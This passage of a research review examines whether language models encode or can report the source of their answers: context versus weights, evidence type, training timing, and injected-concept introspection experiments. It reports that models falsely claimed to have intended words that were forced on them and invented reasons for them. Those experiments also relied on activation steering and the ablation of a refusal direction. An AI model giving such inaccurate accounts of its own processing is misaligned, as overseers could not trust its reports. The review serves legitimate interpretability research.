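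Ying and colleagues also found directions in the activations that each predicted truth for only one kind of statement. They removed the directions that worked for all kinds, then trained new probes on what was left. These probes still did well on the kind of statement they were trained on but were close to chance on the others. Testing a source probe against a single general truth probe may therefore not be enough. If all the inferred claims in a data set are logical, for example, the source probe could be using a direction that encodes only logical truth.

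The text before a statement can also change what a truth probe measures. In one test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then followed this prompt with true or false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because the user now expected falsehoods. A probe that followed only the facts would rank the statements in reverse, with an AUROC near 0, while one that followed the user's expectation would score near 1. Probes trained on the ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently.

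An introduction such as "My unreliable neighbour told me" might have a similar effect. It could change the activations because the claim is a report, because the claim seems less likely to be true, or because the reader expects something false. Comparing this introduction with "I saw" would not separate these explanations.

Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues' prompts about the user's beliefs show how the truth of a claim can affect such measurements. The prompts presented myths and true beliefs in the same template and gave the same evidence for both, that the user believed them, but *B* was 0.6 to 1.0 orders of magnitude higher for the myths at every layer tested. A researcher who used mostly false claims for hearsay and mostly true ones for eyewitness reports could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the source.

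Tayebi Arasteh tested whether evidence strength and truth were separate by comparing the directions of the probes for each. The angle between the two directions was 90 degrees on claims chosen to make evidence strength and truth independent. It was 89.3 degrees on the original claims, but the evidence-strength direction predicted truth on those claims with an AUROC of 0.842. Two directions at nearly a right angle can therefore still carry much of the same information.

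The geometry of high-dimensional activations helps to explain this. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, which Ying and colleagues estimated at fewer than 100 out of 8,192 for their data. Two probes can agree along these directions and still be nearly perpendicular overall. When the researchers weighted each direction by how much the activations varied along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

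Checking what a probe predicts is more informative. On Tayebi Arasteh's balanced claims, the grade direction predicted truth at chance (AUROC 0.504). But almost all the low-grade claims in that set came from one collection of trial results, and the high-grade claims came from others. The AUROC of 0.999 for grade could therefore reflect which collection the claims came from, and the test may show only that this origin did not predict their truth.

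Jeong and colleagues provide better evidence that a probe can detect inference independently of truth. They took solutions that ended in a wrong answer and applied the original probes to steps with and without factual errors. The AUROC for deduction was 0.950 for steps without errors and 0.927 for steps with them. The probe identified mistaken deductions almost as well as correct ones, so it was not mainly detecting correct mathematics.

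When the same claim follows the lunch on the pier, the phone call and the empty berth, the claim apart from its context is equally true and plausible in all three cases. The ferry's departure may still seem more likely after an eyewitness account than after a phone call, and a probe could detect this estimated probability instead of the evidence type. A researcher could ask people how likely the departure is in each context and choose contexts so that all three types have the same average rating, say 80 per cent.

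## Probes for the source of the model's own answer

The ferry sentences have labels because the researcher wrote their contexts, but a model's own answer comes with no label for its source. If a model reads a passage about France that mentions Paris and then names Paris as the capital, researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the name came from the passage or from the weights. To train a probe to distinguish the two, they first need examples in which they know the source.

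### Labels from a contradiction

Researchers can create such examples by making the two sources disagree, as Du and colleagues did with London and Paris. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure for labelling answers. They first ask a model to complete "Harare is the capital city of". If it answers "Zimbabwe", they record that as its stored answer. They would also record a false answer, because they want to know what training left in the weights. They then pick an answer to which the model gives a very low probability, such as "Florida", and put a statement containing it before the same query: "Harare is the capital city of Florida. Harare is the capital city of".

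If the model now answers "Florida", the label is "context", and if it answers "Zimbabwe", the label is "weights". The researchers discard any other answer. These are three of their cases:

| Statement in the prompt | Stored answer | New answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harare is the capital city of Florida | Zimbabwe | Zimbabwe | Weights |
| The Kingdom of Hungary had its capital as Connecticut | Budapest | Connecticut | Context |
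| Craiova is located in the continent of India | Europe | Romania | None |

The Craiova case shows a weakness of the procedure. The model's answer, "Romania", almost certainly came from the weights, since Craiova is a Romanian city and the word "Romania" isn't in the prompt. But the procedure doesn't label it, because it doesn't match the stored answer "Europe". The labels therefore cover only cases where the model repeats one of two expected answers.

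The "context" label may also cover answers that the model merely copied from the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which uses the same prompts, explains that the query is repeated to trigger the model's induction mechanism, which continues a repeated phrase with whatever followed it earlier. A model can produce "Connecticut" this way without processing the sentence as information about Hungary.

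### The 2024 probes

Tighidet and colleagues applied this procedure to four open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at several tokens, including the last token of the false answer and the last token of the query, and trained linear probes on them to predict the label. The facts fell into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media, and they tested each probe on a group that was absent from its training data. The two labels were equally common.

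The probe reached its highest accuracy, 87 per cent, on the small model Pythia 1.4B, at layer 15 and the end of the query. Every prompt contained a false statement in the same format, so the probe cannot have scored well by detecting that a statement was present. It also could not rely on particular place names, because it worked on other kinds of facts.

However, the 87 per cent is the best result from many combinations of model, layer and token. The models answered from the context much more often than from their weights, so the researchers dropped most of the "context" examples to balance the labels. Accuracy varied depending on which examples they kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

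A probe could also predict these labels from how familiar the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each subject occurs in the Pile, the large public text collection used to train Pythia. Subjects were significantly more frequent when the model answered from its weights than when it followed the context, so a probe that detected only whether a name is well known would do better than chance. Probes on the first token of the prompt scored about 50 per cent, but this may not rule out familiarity as the explanation. The first token of "Harney County" is at most "Harney", and the activations may not reflect how familiar the full name is until its last token.

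The probes also worked at the end of the false statement, at the word "Florida", before the model had processed the query. They are therefore probably predicting which source the model will use, which depends on things such as familiarity, instead of detecting which source it is already using.

### One source at a time

In normal use, a passage usually agrees with what a model has stored or adds to it. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that labels based on contradictions mix up the source of an answer with how a model settles a conflict. Their dataset, AttriWiki, avoids contradictions by making only one source available at a time.

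The researchers started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini select up to three names from each passage. One passage describes the Battle of Evesham in 1265, in which Prince Edward led the forces of his father, King Henry III. To test whether a model has stored the king's name, the researchers ask it a direct question, have it complete a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and give it the passage cut off just before the name.

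If the model produces "King Henry III" in any of the three tests, the name counts as known. GPT-4o mini then removes every mention of it from the passage and adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The king of England during the battle was named", which the model can complete only from its weights. If the model fails all three tests, the name counts as unknown and stays in the passage, so the model has to read it there. GPT-4o mini then removes a different name instead, so that both kinds of passage have been edited.

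This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main probe applied one linear classifier to a weighted average of the activations from all layers, with the weights learned in training. No Wikipedia article contributed examples to both the training set and the test set.

They measured performance with macro-F1. For one label, say "context", precision is the share of the probe's "context" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true "context" examples that it finds. F1 combines the two:

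F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It is 1 for a perfect classifier. If the labels are equally common, it is about 0.5 for random guessing and 0.33 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

| Model | Macro-F1 at the first token of the answer | Macro-F1 at the last token of the name | Accuracy on SQuAD | Accuracy on WebQuestions |
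|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.919 | 0.948 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.922 | 0.958 | 91.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.912 | 0.935 | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The highest score was 0.961, for a small neural network on Mistral 7B, so the simpler linear probe did almost as well. The last two columns show results on existing question sets that the probe wasn't trained on. Each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the researchers used only questions the model couldn't answer without the paragraph. WebQuestions has no paragraphs, so the model has to answer from its weights.

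Brink and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the passages alone, and these classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.68. Passages with well-known names tend to use words such as "countries", and passages with obscure names tend to mention towns. The activations contain more information than this difference in vocabulary.

A tougher baseline would also use the model's answer. In AttriWiki's reading examples the name is in the passage, and in the recall examples GPT-4o mini has deleted it, so a program that searched the prompt for the model's answer would label most examples correctly without any activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a related question, whether activations reveal if an answer is correct, and found that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer did as well as probes or better. It also found that flawed labels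 can create a signal that persists in new data, so good transfer is not enough to show that the labels were sound.

### Reading a passage or detecting one

Because prompts for reading and prompts for recall have different forms, a probe might produce these results by detecting that a passage is present, without detecting whether the model used it.

The high accuracy on SQuAD and WebQuestions does nothing to answer this objection. Every SQuAD prompt contains a paragraph and no WebQuestions prompt does, so a classifier that looked for the word "Context" at the start of the prompt would score 100 per cent on both. AttriWiki itself is more informative, because all of its prompts contain a passage. But there the label coincides with two other properties, namely whether the answer is in the prompt and whether the model had stored it. Brink and colleagues ran further tests that separate some of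 these properties:

| Test | Passage in the prompt | Answer in the prompt | Answer stored in the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | No | 92–99.6% "context" |
| WebQuestions | No | No | Yes | 96–99.6% "weights" |
| Irrelevant passage | Yes | No | Yes | 92% "weights" |
| Decoy | Yes | Yes, in an unrelated passage | Yes | 72% "weights" |
| Both sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87% "context" |

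When the model had stored the fact and the prompt contained a random, irrelevant paragraph, the probe still attributed 92 per cent of the answers to the weights. This rules out the original objection, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would have attributed all the answers to the context.

When the answer was available from both the context and the model's weights, the probe labelled the source "context" 87 per cent of the time. If it were simply detecting stored facts, it would have labelled the source "weights". The 87 per cent is not a measure of accuracy, because nobody knows which source the model used in these cases.

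The decoys are paragraphs that contain the right name but have nothing to do with the question. They test whether the probe only detects the answer's presence in the prompt. A probe that only matched words would output "context" every time. The linear probe output "weights" in 72 per cent of cases, 20 points lower than with ordinary irrelevant passages, so the presence of the name did influence it. The small neural network's rate fell to 54 per cent.

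In both the decoy prompts and the prompts that offer both sources, the model has stored the fact and the prompt contains the answer. The passage answers the question only in the second set, where the probe's share of "context" verdicts is 87 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the decoys. This difference is fairly good evidence that the probe responds to more than matching words. However, the researchers did not check that the decoy passages were unrelated in meaning, and the two sets may contain different questions.

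A probe that detects whether the passage answers the question would pass every test in the table. But that is a property of the prompt, and the model can ignore the passage even when it contains the answer. The contradictory prompts from 2024 help because the false statement is always present and only the model's response varies. Without retraining, the AttriWiki probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 on these prompts, about 4 to 13 points higher than probes built with the 2024 method.

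Part of that advantage may come from where the probes read the activations. The 2024 probes use only activations from the prompt, while the AttriWiki probe uses those at the first token of the answer. If that token begins a word repeated from the prompt, such as "Florida", the activations could easily reflect the repetition. Performance also varied with the topic. On facts about companies and products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, the score for Mistral 7B was 0.37, barely better than always giving the same answer.

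No single alternative explains all these results well, so the probe plausibly detects something close to use of the passage. A more direct test would use prompts that offer both sources and replace "King Henry III" in the passage with another king's name. The model's answer should usually change with the passage if the probe had predicted "context" and usually stay the same if it had predicted "weights".

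Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's labels with the models' errors. When a model had stored the answer and the passage was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70 per cent more frequent if the probe's label was "context". When the model had to read the answer from the passage, errors were about 30 per cent more frequent if the label was "weights". These increases are relative, so if a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong when it uses the right source, a 70 per cent increase means 51 wrong answers.

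An answer copied from an irrelevant paragraph is almost certain to be wrong, so a working probe should produce this pattern. A probe that partly measures uncertainty would produce it too, because the reading examples in AttriWiki all involve names that the model failed to recall. Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the right source, because a model can misremember a fact or misread a passage.

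*LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a method that needs no source labels. It scores parametric knowledge by how much the model's feedforward layers, which transform each token's activations separately, change the probabilities of the next word. This assumes that stored facts enter through those layers. The score can be useful if the assumption holds, but a high value is not independent evidence that an answer came from the weights.

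### Activations with and without the passage

Sources are hardest to tell apart when a passage repeats something that was in the training data, because the model can then write the same correct answer from either source. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named for this problem and tries to distinguish the two sources by how the passage changes the model's activations.

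Their method runs the model twice, once with the passage and once without it. It subtracts the second set of activations from the first and measures how far the difference points in a chosen direction. Suppose the activations at one layer are (3, 1) with the passage and (1, 2) without it, so the difference is (2, −1). If the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the result is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. The method calculates one such number for each of roughly 10 to 23 layers, and a linear classifier combines them.

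The classifier predicted whether a passage had been in the model's training data. The researchers tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages. They treated passages from before 20 March 2017 as seen in training and those from after 1 February 2018 as unseen. AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the text.

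Yu and colleagues stress that this doesn't show which source the model used for any particular answer. A model can answer by reading a passage even if it saw that passage in training, and it can answer from its weights even if the passage is new. At best, the method can show that a passage was familiar, which makes recall possible.

Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the two groups of passages also differ in date. The models date from 2024, and their training data probably included Wikipedia text from well after February 2018, so it may have contained many of the supposedly unseen passages. The classifier could instead be separating older topics from newer ones. Matching the groups by topic changed the AUROC by at most 0.06 but did not remove the difference in dates. Training a word-count classifier on the passages would show how much of the result their wording could explain.

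On a different benchmark, MIMIR, the method performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen texts coming from different domains. This explanation is hard to accept, because a difference in domain should normally make two groups easier to separate, and the method reached 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books that they describe as split by domain. The failure on MIMIR fits at least as well with the possibility that the method detects something other than training exposure on the other sets.

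In the same study, the AUROC for Mistral 7B rose from 0.825 to 0.969 when the researchers used the labels to choose the direction. Part of this rise may be due to overfitting, because they chose the direction using 100 of the 250 passages and then included those 100 in the evaluation.

Comparing the two runs is still sensible because it removes whatever the activations would have contained without the passage. Yu and colleagues say that the next step requires examples in which the researcher has forced the model to use one source. AttriWiki's prompts come close to this, so it would make sense to try the method on them.

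### Recall and inference

A model can also work out an answer that is stated in neither the prompt nor its training data. A person doing this would be inferring a fact rather than remembering it. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar difference in four families of open models.

They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and questions that call for memory, such as one about the capital of the USA. They averaged the last-token activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated the two groups in all four families, in both English and Chinese and across several question formats.

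The separation was also gradual. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large exam-style collection requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation between these ratings and the questions' positions along the direction was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which probably need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle. Shifting the activations along the direction improved the models' answers, though such interventions raise separate questions.

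This is good evidence that the activations encode what kind of question the model has received, but much weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer. The researchers recorded the activations before the model had written any of the answer, and the groups differ in subject as well as in the reasoning they need. If a model had memorised "(5+2)*3 = 21" from a textbook, its activations would probably still fall on the reasoning side, because the question looks like arithmetic.

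Later work has mostly kept this contrast. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) computes the direction from multi-step mathematics and factual questions, and uses it to vary a model's responses during training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, and examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. Neither paper compares cases where a model reaches the same answer by recall and by inference.

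Another study, *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025), suggests that reasoning has more in common with reading from the context than with recalling facts. The researchers replaced some unusually large numbers that models use to decide which earlier tokens to draw on. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy at finding a short code hidden in a text fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 9 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.9 to 4.0 per cent, but on facts about cities only from 99.4 to 88.2 per cent.

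But the damage may have been more general. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell to 11 per cent, although guessing would give about 50. The model was probably no longer giving usable answers to these prompts, and its output had also become very repetitive. The disruption may have left the model able to answer short factual questions but unable to handle longer prompts. Solving a mathematics problem also requires reading it, so the fall in mathematics performance can't show that reasoning itself depends on those numbers.

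A cleaner comparison would keep the question and the answer the same. Researchers could train a model on text about invented people, which would say that half of them were born in France and the other half in Lyon, without naming the country for the second half. The answer to "In which country was this person born?" would be "France" for everyone, but the model could recall it for the first half and would have to infer it for the second. If a probe could distinguish the two groups on people it had not been trained on, neither the question's topic nor the answer could explain the result. The researchers would still have to check that both groups' names were equally familiar to the model and that it answered equally well for both.

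### When the model learned a fact

Activations might also contain information about the training documents a fact came from. Invented names are useful for testing this too, because the researcher controls everything the model learns about them. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used them in *Fresh in memory* to test whether activations show when a model learned something.

The researchers took facts about 16,000 historical people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf". They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on one group after another. They then asked the model the same kind of question about every person, such as what "sjdhf" stands for, and recorded its activations. The question's wording was new to the model and contained no information about the training order.

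The average activations of the six groups lay roughly along a line, in the order of training. The researchers chose the direction of this line using two of their four training runs, but the order was also right in the other two. Six points would fall into the right order by chance once in 720 attempts. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for people outside the probe's training data. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when all six groups were mixed together from the start.

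It is less clear what this direction represents. When the researchers trained the model on an early group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line, which suggests that the direction tracks the latest exposure. But a group also moved that way when the model trained on it for 15 passes instead of 5, so the direction might represent something like how strongly the model has learned a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the groups on 13 simple measures related to activation size and the model's confidence, which removed only a small part of the signal.

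After 30 more training passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy. With extra training on the task, the model itself could report which of two stages a name came from with about 80 per cent accuracy. This doesn't show that models use the information in ordinary answers.

The result was much weaker for individual facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe correctly identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question, such as when the person was born, only about 60 per cent of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. The model seems to retain a rough trace of when a name appeared in training, but hardly any trace of when it learned a particular fact about the person.

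Knowing when something was learned is also different from knowing its source. A person may remember learning something last week without remembering whether they read it or heard it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention earlier evidence that activations can encode how reliable a training source was, but only in some settings. Brink and colleagues mention models designed to store identifiers for their training documents. These would show that a model can learn to keep a record of its sources, but not that ordinary training produces one.

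Researchers could use the invented names to look for a representation of evidence type. Half of the people could appear in eyewitness accounts ("I saw Davin Orlo leave the harbour") and half in hearsay ("I was told that Mira Teld left the harbour"), with both kinds mixed throughout training so that evidence type did not correlate with training order. The researchers would then ask neutral questions about everyone and train a probe to predict how the model had learned about each person. A positive result would show that the model had retained information about the source, but that information could still be an association between a name and words such as "told". The hearsay would therefore need several different markers, with some held out from the probe's training data.

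## Whether models can report where their content came from

A probe needs labelled examples and access to a model's activations. It would be much simpler to ask the model whether it read an answer in the passage or already knew it. Models answer such questions readily, but they may be guessing from how the conversation looks, so their answers are evidence about the source only if the experiment rules out such guessing.

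### Perceived or imagined

Psychologists use the term source monitoring for how people judge where a memory came from, such as which of two friends told them some news. Reality monitoring is the special case in which people judge whether they perceived something or only imagined it, as when someone wonders whether they locked the front door or just thought about locking it.

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people infer a memory's source from its other features. Memories of perceived things tend to contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined things contain more traces of the thinking that produced them (summarised in Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*). If the traveller remembers how stiff the key was, for example, they probably did lock the door.

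These features can mislead people. If someone reads "bed" and has to think of a related word, "sleep" comes to mind so easily that they remember little about thinking of it, and they may later believe they read it.

For a language model, the nearest equivalents of perceived and imagined content are text it received and text it generated. Eyewitness accounts and hearsay are both received text, so a model could do this kind of reality monitoring perfectly without distinguishing between types of evidence.

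### Given words and made-up words

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a test designed for humans to six open models: four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. On half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received one word and had to make up the second. In both cases, it then had to say whether the second word was external (given) or internal (made up).

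All six models correctly answered "internal" for every word they had made up. This is weak evidence of source monitoring, because the incomplete pair and the model's own word were still in its input, where it could check them. A preference for answering "internal" would also help, since a model that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent on its own words and 0 on given ones. The smaller Gemma seems to have had this preference, because it also called about half of the given words internal when the steps came as separate messages.

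Accuracy on given words ranged from 47.9 per cent for that model to 100 per cent for Llama 3.3, and copying errors explain much of this range. Models sometimes wrote a different word from the one in the prompt, and were then much more likely to call it internal. That answer is arguably correct, since the model produced that word itself. A statistical analysis predicted that, without copying errors, every model it could estimate reliably would be at least 90.9 per cent accurate. But copying errors don't explain everything. Among the words it copied correctly, the smaller Gemma was right about all 53 when it did the whole task in one reply, but about only 53.5 per cent of 129 when the steps were separate.

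In a second experiment, the models went through a whole list of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the words they were given and 38 per cent of the words they produced. Ranjan and colleagues say that Johnson and Raye's account predicts this advantage for given words, but a general tendency to answer "external" would produce it too. One version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified the source of every word it had produced in 376 of 400 runs.

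The measure *d*′ allows for such preferences by comparing how often a model answers "internal" for its own words and for words it was given. It was about zero for most models without feedback, so they could hardly distinguish the two. Llama 3.3 could distinguish them, with a *d*′ of 2.0 on the shorter lists, which corresponds to about 84 per cent correct for a model with no preference.

Llama's success could still come from finding the pair in the conversation and checking whether it was complete, which anyone with the transcript could do. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the researchers kept the software's default limit on conversation length. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, some models may have been answering about text that was no longer in their input.

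### A concept inserted into the activations

To rule out looking back, a researcher needs a source that leaves no trace in the text. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created one by changing the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The experiment then added this direction, known as a steering vector, while the model was answering a question:

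new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to answer yes before mentioning the concept, and then name it. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it was writing about bread.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an insertion in 100 trials without one. The insertions didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the successes.

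Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an inserted concept with text, by giving them a sentence and inserting an unrelated concept at the same tokens. The models could often repeat the sentence when asked to, and name the concept when asked in a separate prompt what word they were thinking about. All the models did this well above chance. However, each prompt specified which content to retrieve, so a model that can follow both instructions may still be unable to say whether it read a given word, such as "bread".

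A third experiment came closer to a judgement about source. Lindsey forced models to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. They claimed to have intended it more often when Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into their activations before the forced reply. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the claim must have depended on the earlier activations. Inserting the concept after the reply had no similar effect.

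The model's claim was still false, because Lindsey had supplied the word. The model also made up a reason for having thought of bread. People do something similar in choice-blindness experiments, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

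### Seen or thought

Models that process images allow a closer parallel with reality monitoring. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six such models an image and injected a concept on some trials. The models had to name the main object in the image, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought.

Gemma 3 27B performed best. With a plain grey image, it named the injected concept as a thought but did not report seeing it in 34.7 per cent of trials. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only 3 times. Injecting the concept "dog" might make a model say "dog" whatever the question, so the researchers also asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact word in 3.3 per cent of these trials, compared with 31.3 per cent in the main task under the same strict scoring.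 None of the four other models that allowed this comparison named the concept more often when asked about thoughts.

Gemma's reports of the source were much less stable, even when the image was always grey:

| Condition | Named only as a thought | Reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Prompt doesn't say that thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
| Direction from images, inserted at the image's tokens | 0% | 46.7% |

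A model that reports the image-based direction as something it saw is not clearly making a mistake. If the inserted activations resemble those a picture of a pizza would produce, "pizza" is a reasonable answer given the only information the model has. The effect of removing one sentence from the prompt is stronger evidence against the claim that models can report where their content came from, because the insertion was the same both times. When the prompt asked about injection before asking what was in the image, the model never named the concept as a thought.

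Images also interfered with the reports. A picture of an unrelated object lowered the rate from 34.7 per cent to 2.7 per cent. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of pictures although nothing had been injected. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

### Training, mechanism and replication

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked in open models for the computation that produces these reports. Lindsey is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of the original. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 per cent of fairly weak insertions and had no false positives. It had none with several prompts, but it did have some with a prompt that hinted at what an insertion is like and with one that didn't mention insertion.

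The base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested successive training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. Its false positives fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

In the proposed mechanism, some patterns in the activations respond to the disturbance soon after the insertion and suppress later patterns that would otherwise make the model answer "no". If the suppression were too weak, a model could detect a disturbance and still answer "no". Consistent with this, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

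Naming the concept relies mostly on other, later layers than detecting it, so a model can detect a concept without naming it correctly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

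One attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment, using the very large open model Llama 3.1 405B, had no successes in 400 trials with insertions and no false positives in 80 without. Weak insertions had no visible effect, and strong ones turned the model's answers into nonsense. The attempt used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and many of the 400 trials used strengths that may have been unsuitable, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Still, it is unlikely, given this failure, that every large model trained as an assistant will reproduce Lindsey's result under similar conditions.

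### Caused by a state or about it

An inserted concept can cause a report that isn't about the insertion. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The message would be accurate, and the activations would cause it, but the program would only be reacting to their size.

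Lindsey's experiment compared altered activations with normal ones, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials. Labels that always coincide in a probe's training data cause the same problem. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with normal activations and an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

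Llama 3.1 70B passed the original kind of test, detecting a substantial share of insertions with few false positives. This was easier than the 405B model's task, which also required naming the concept. But Llama 3.1 70B also reported an injected thought on many trials where only the prompt was unusual. It performed near chance when the researchers had it choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B also passed the simpler test, Gemma less cleanly, and failed the one with three options. The models could apparently tell that something was odd, but not whether it came from the text or their activations.

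The same study re-examined self-reports about context knowledge and parametric knowledge, which are the most relevant to where a model's answers come from. An earlier experiment had used a model's activations to calculate how strongly it favoured a stored answer, such as Paris, or a contradicting answer from the prompt, such as Rome. It sorted these scores into three levels, and the model had to predict the level after seeing 30 examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the stored answer and 54 per cent for the contradicting one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three equally common levels.

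Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It scored 50 and 55 per cent. The names alone could therefore have been enough for the model, so its score is no longer evidence that it read its activations. The cue may be how familiar the names are, as with the 2024 probes. The classifier had far more training examples than the model had in its prompt, so the classifier's success doesn't show that the model used the same shortcut.

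Researchers disagree about what a self-report must satisfy to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only a suitable causal connection between the internal state and the report. Lindsey also requires that the connection not run through the model's own written output, and that the model represent the fact that it is in that state. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement. Singh and colleagues share it and argue that accurate reports alone can never establish that a model meets it.

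Most of the evidence that models can report their sources fails even a less demanding standard, which is that the report should change when the source changes and stay the same when something else changes, such as how familiar a name is. Training a model to report its states doesn't guarantee that its reports will meet this standard. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary fine-tuning led models to rely on signals that merely correlate with the state. Training them on states that the researchers had altered made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

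### Re-reading the transcript

A report that depends on the transcript can be accurate and useful. If a model says "the passage gives the king's name", a reader can check the passage. Šekrst and Geld cite a distinction that the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew between reporting information attended to during a task and explaining the reasons for a decision. "I answered from the passage" is an explanation, and a reader can't confirm it from the passage, which would look the same if the model had ignored it.

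A model's report about itself can be compared with what another reader infers from the same transcript. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. A model can guess its temperature from its own text, since erratic prose suggests a high one. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, so their reports gave no evidence that they had access to anything beyond the text.

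Researchers can also keep the transcript identical with and without an inserted concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the earlier part of a conversation, and removed the insertion before asking about it. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its later layers contained a clear signal of the insertion. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to insertions rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its choices among nine concepts carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right one, so it identified the concept better than chance but far from reliably.

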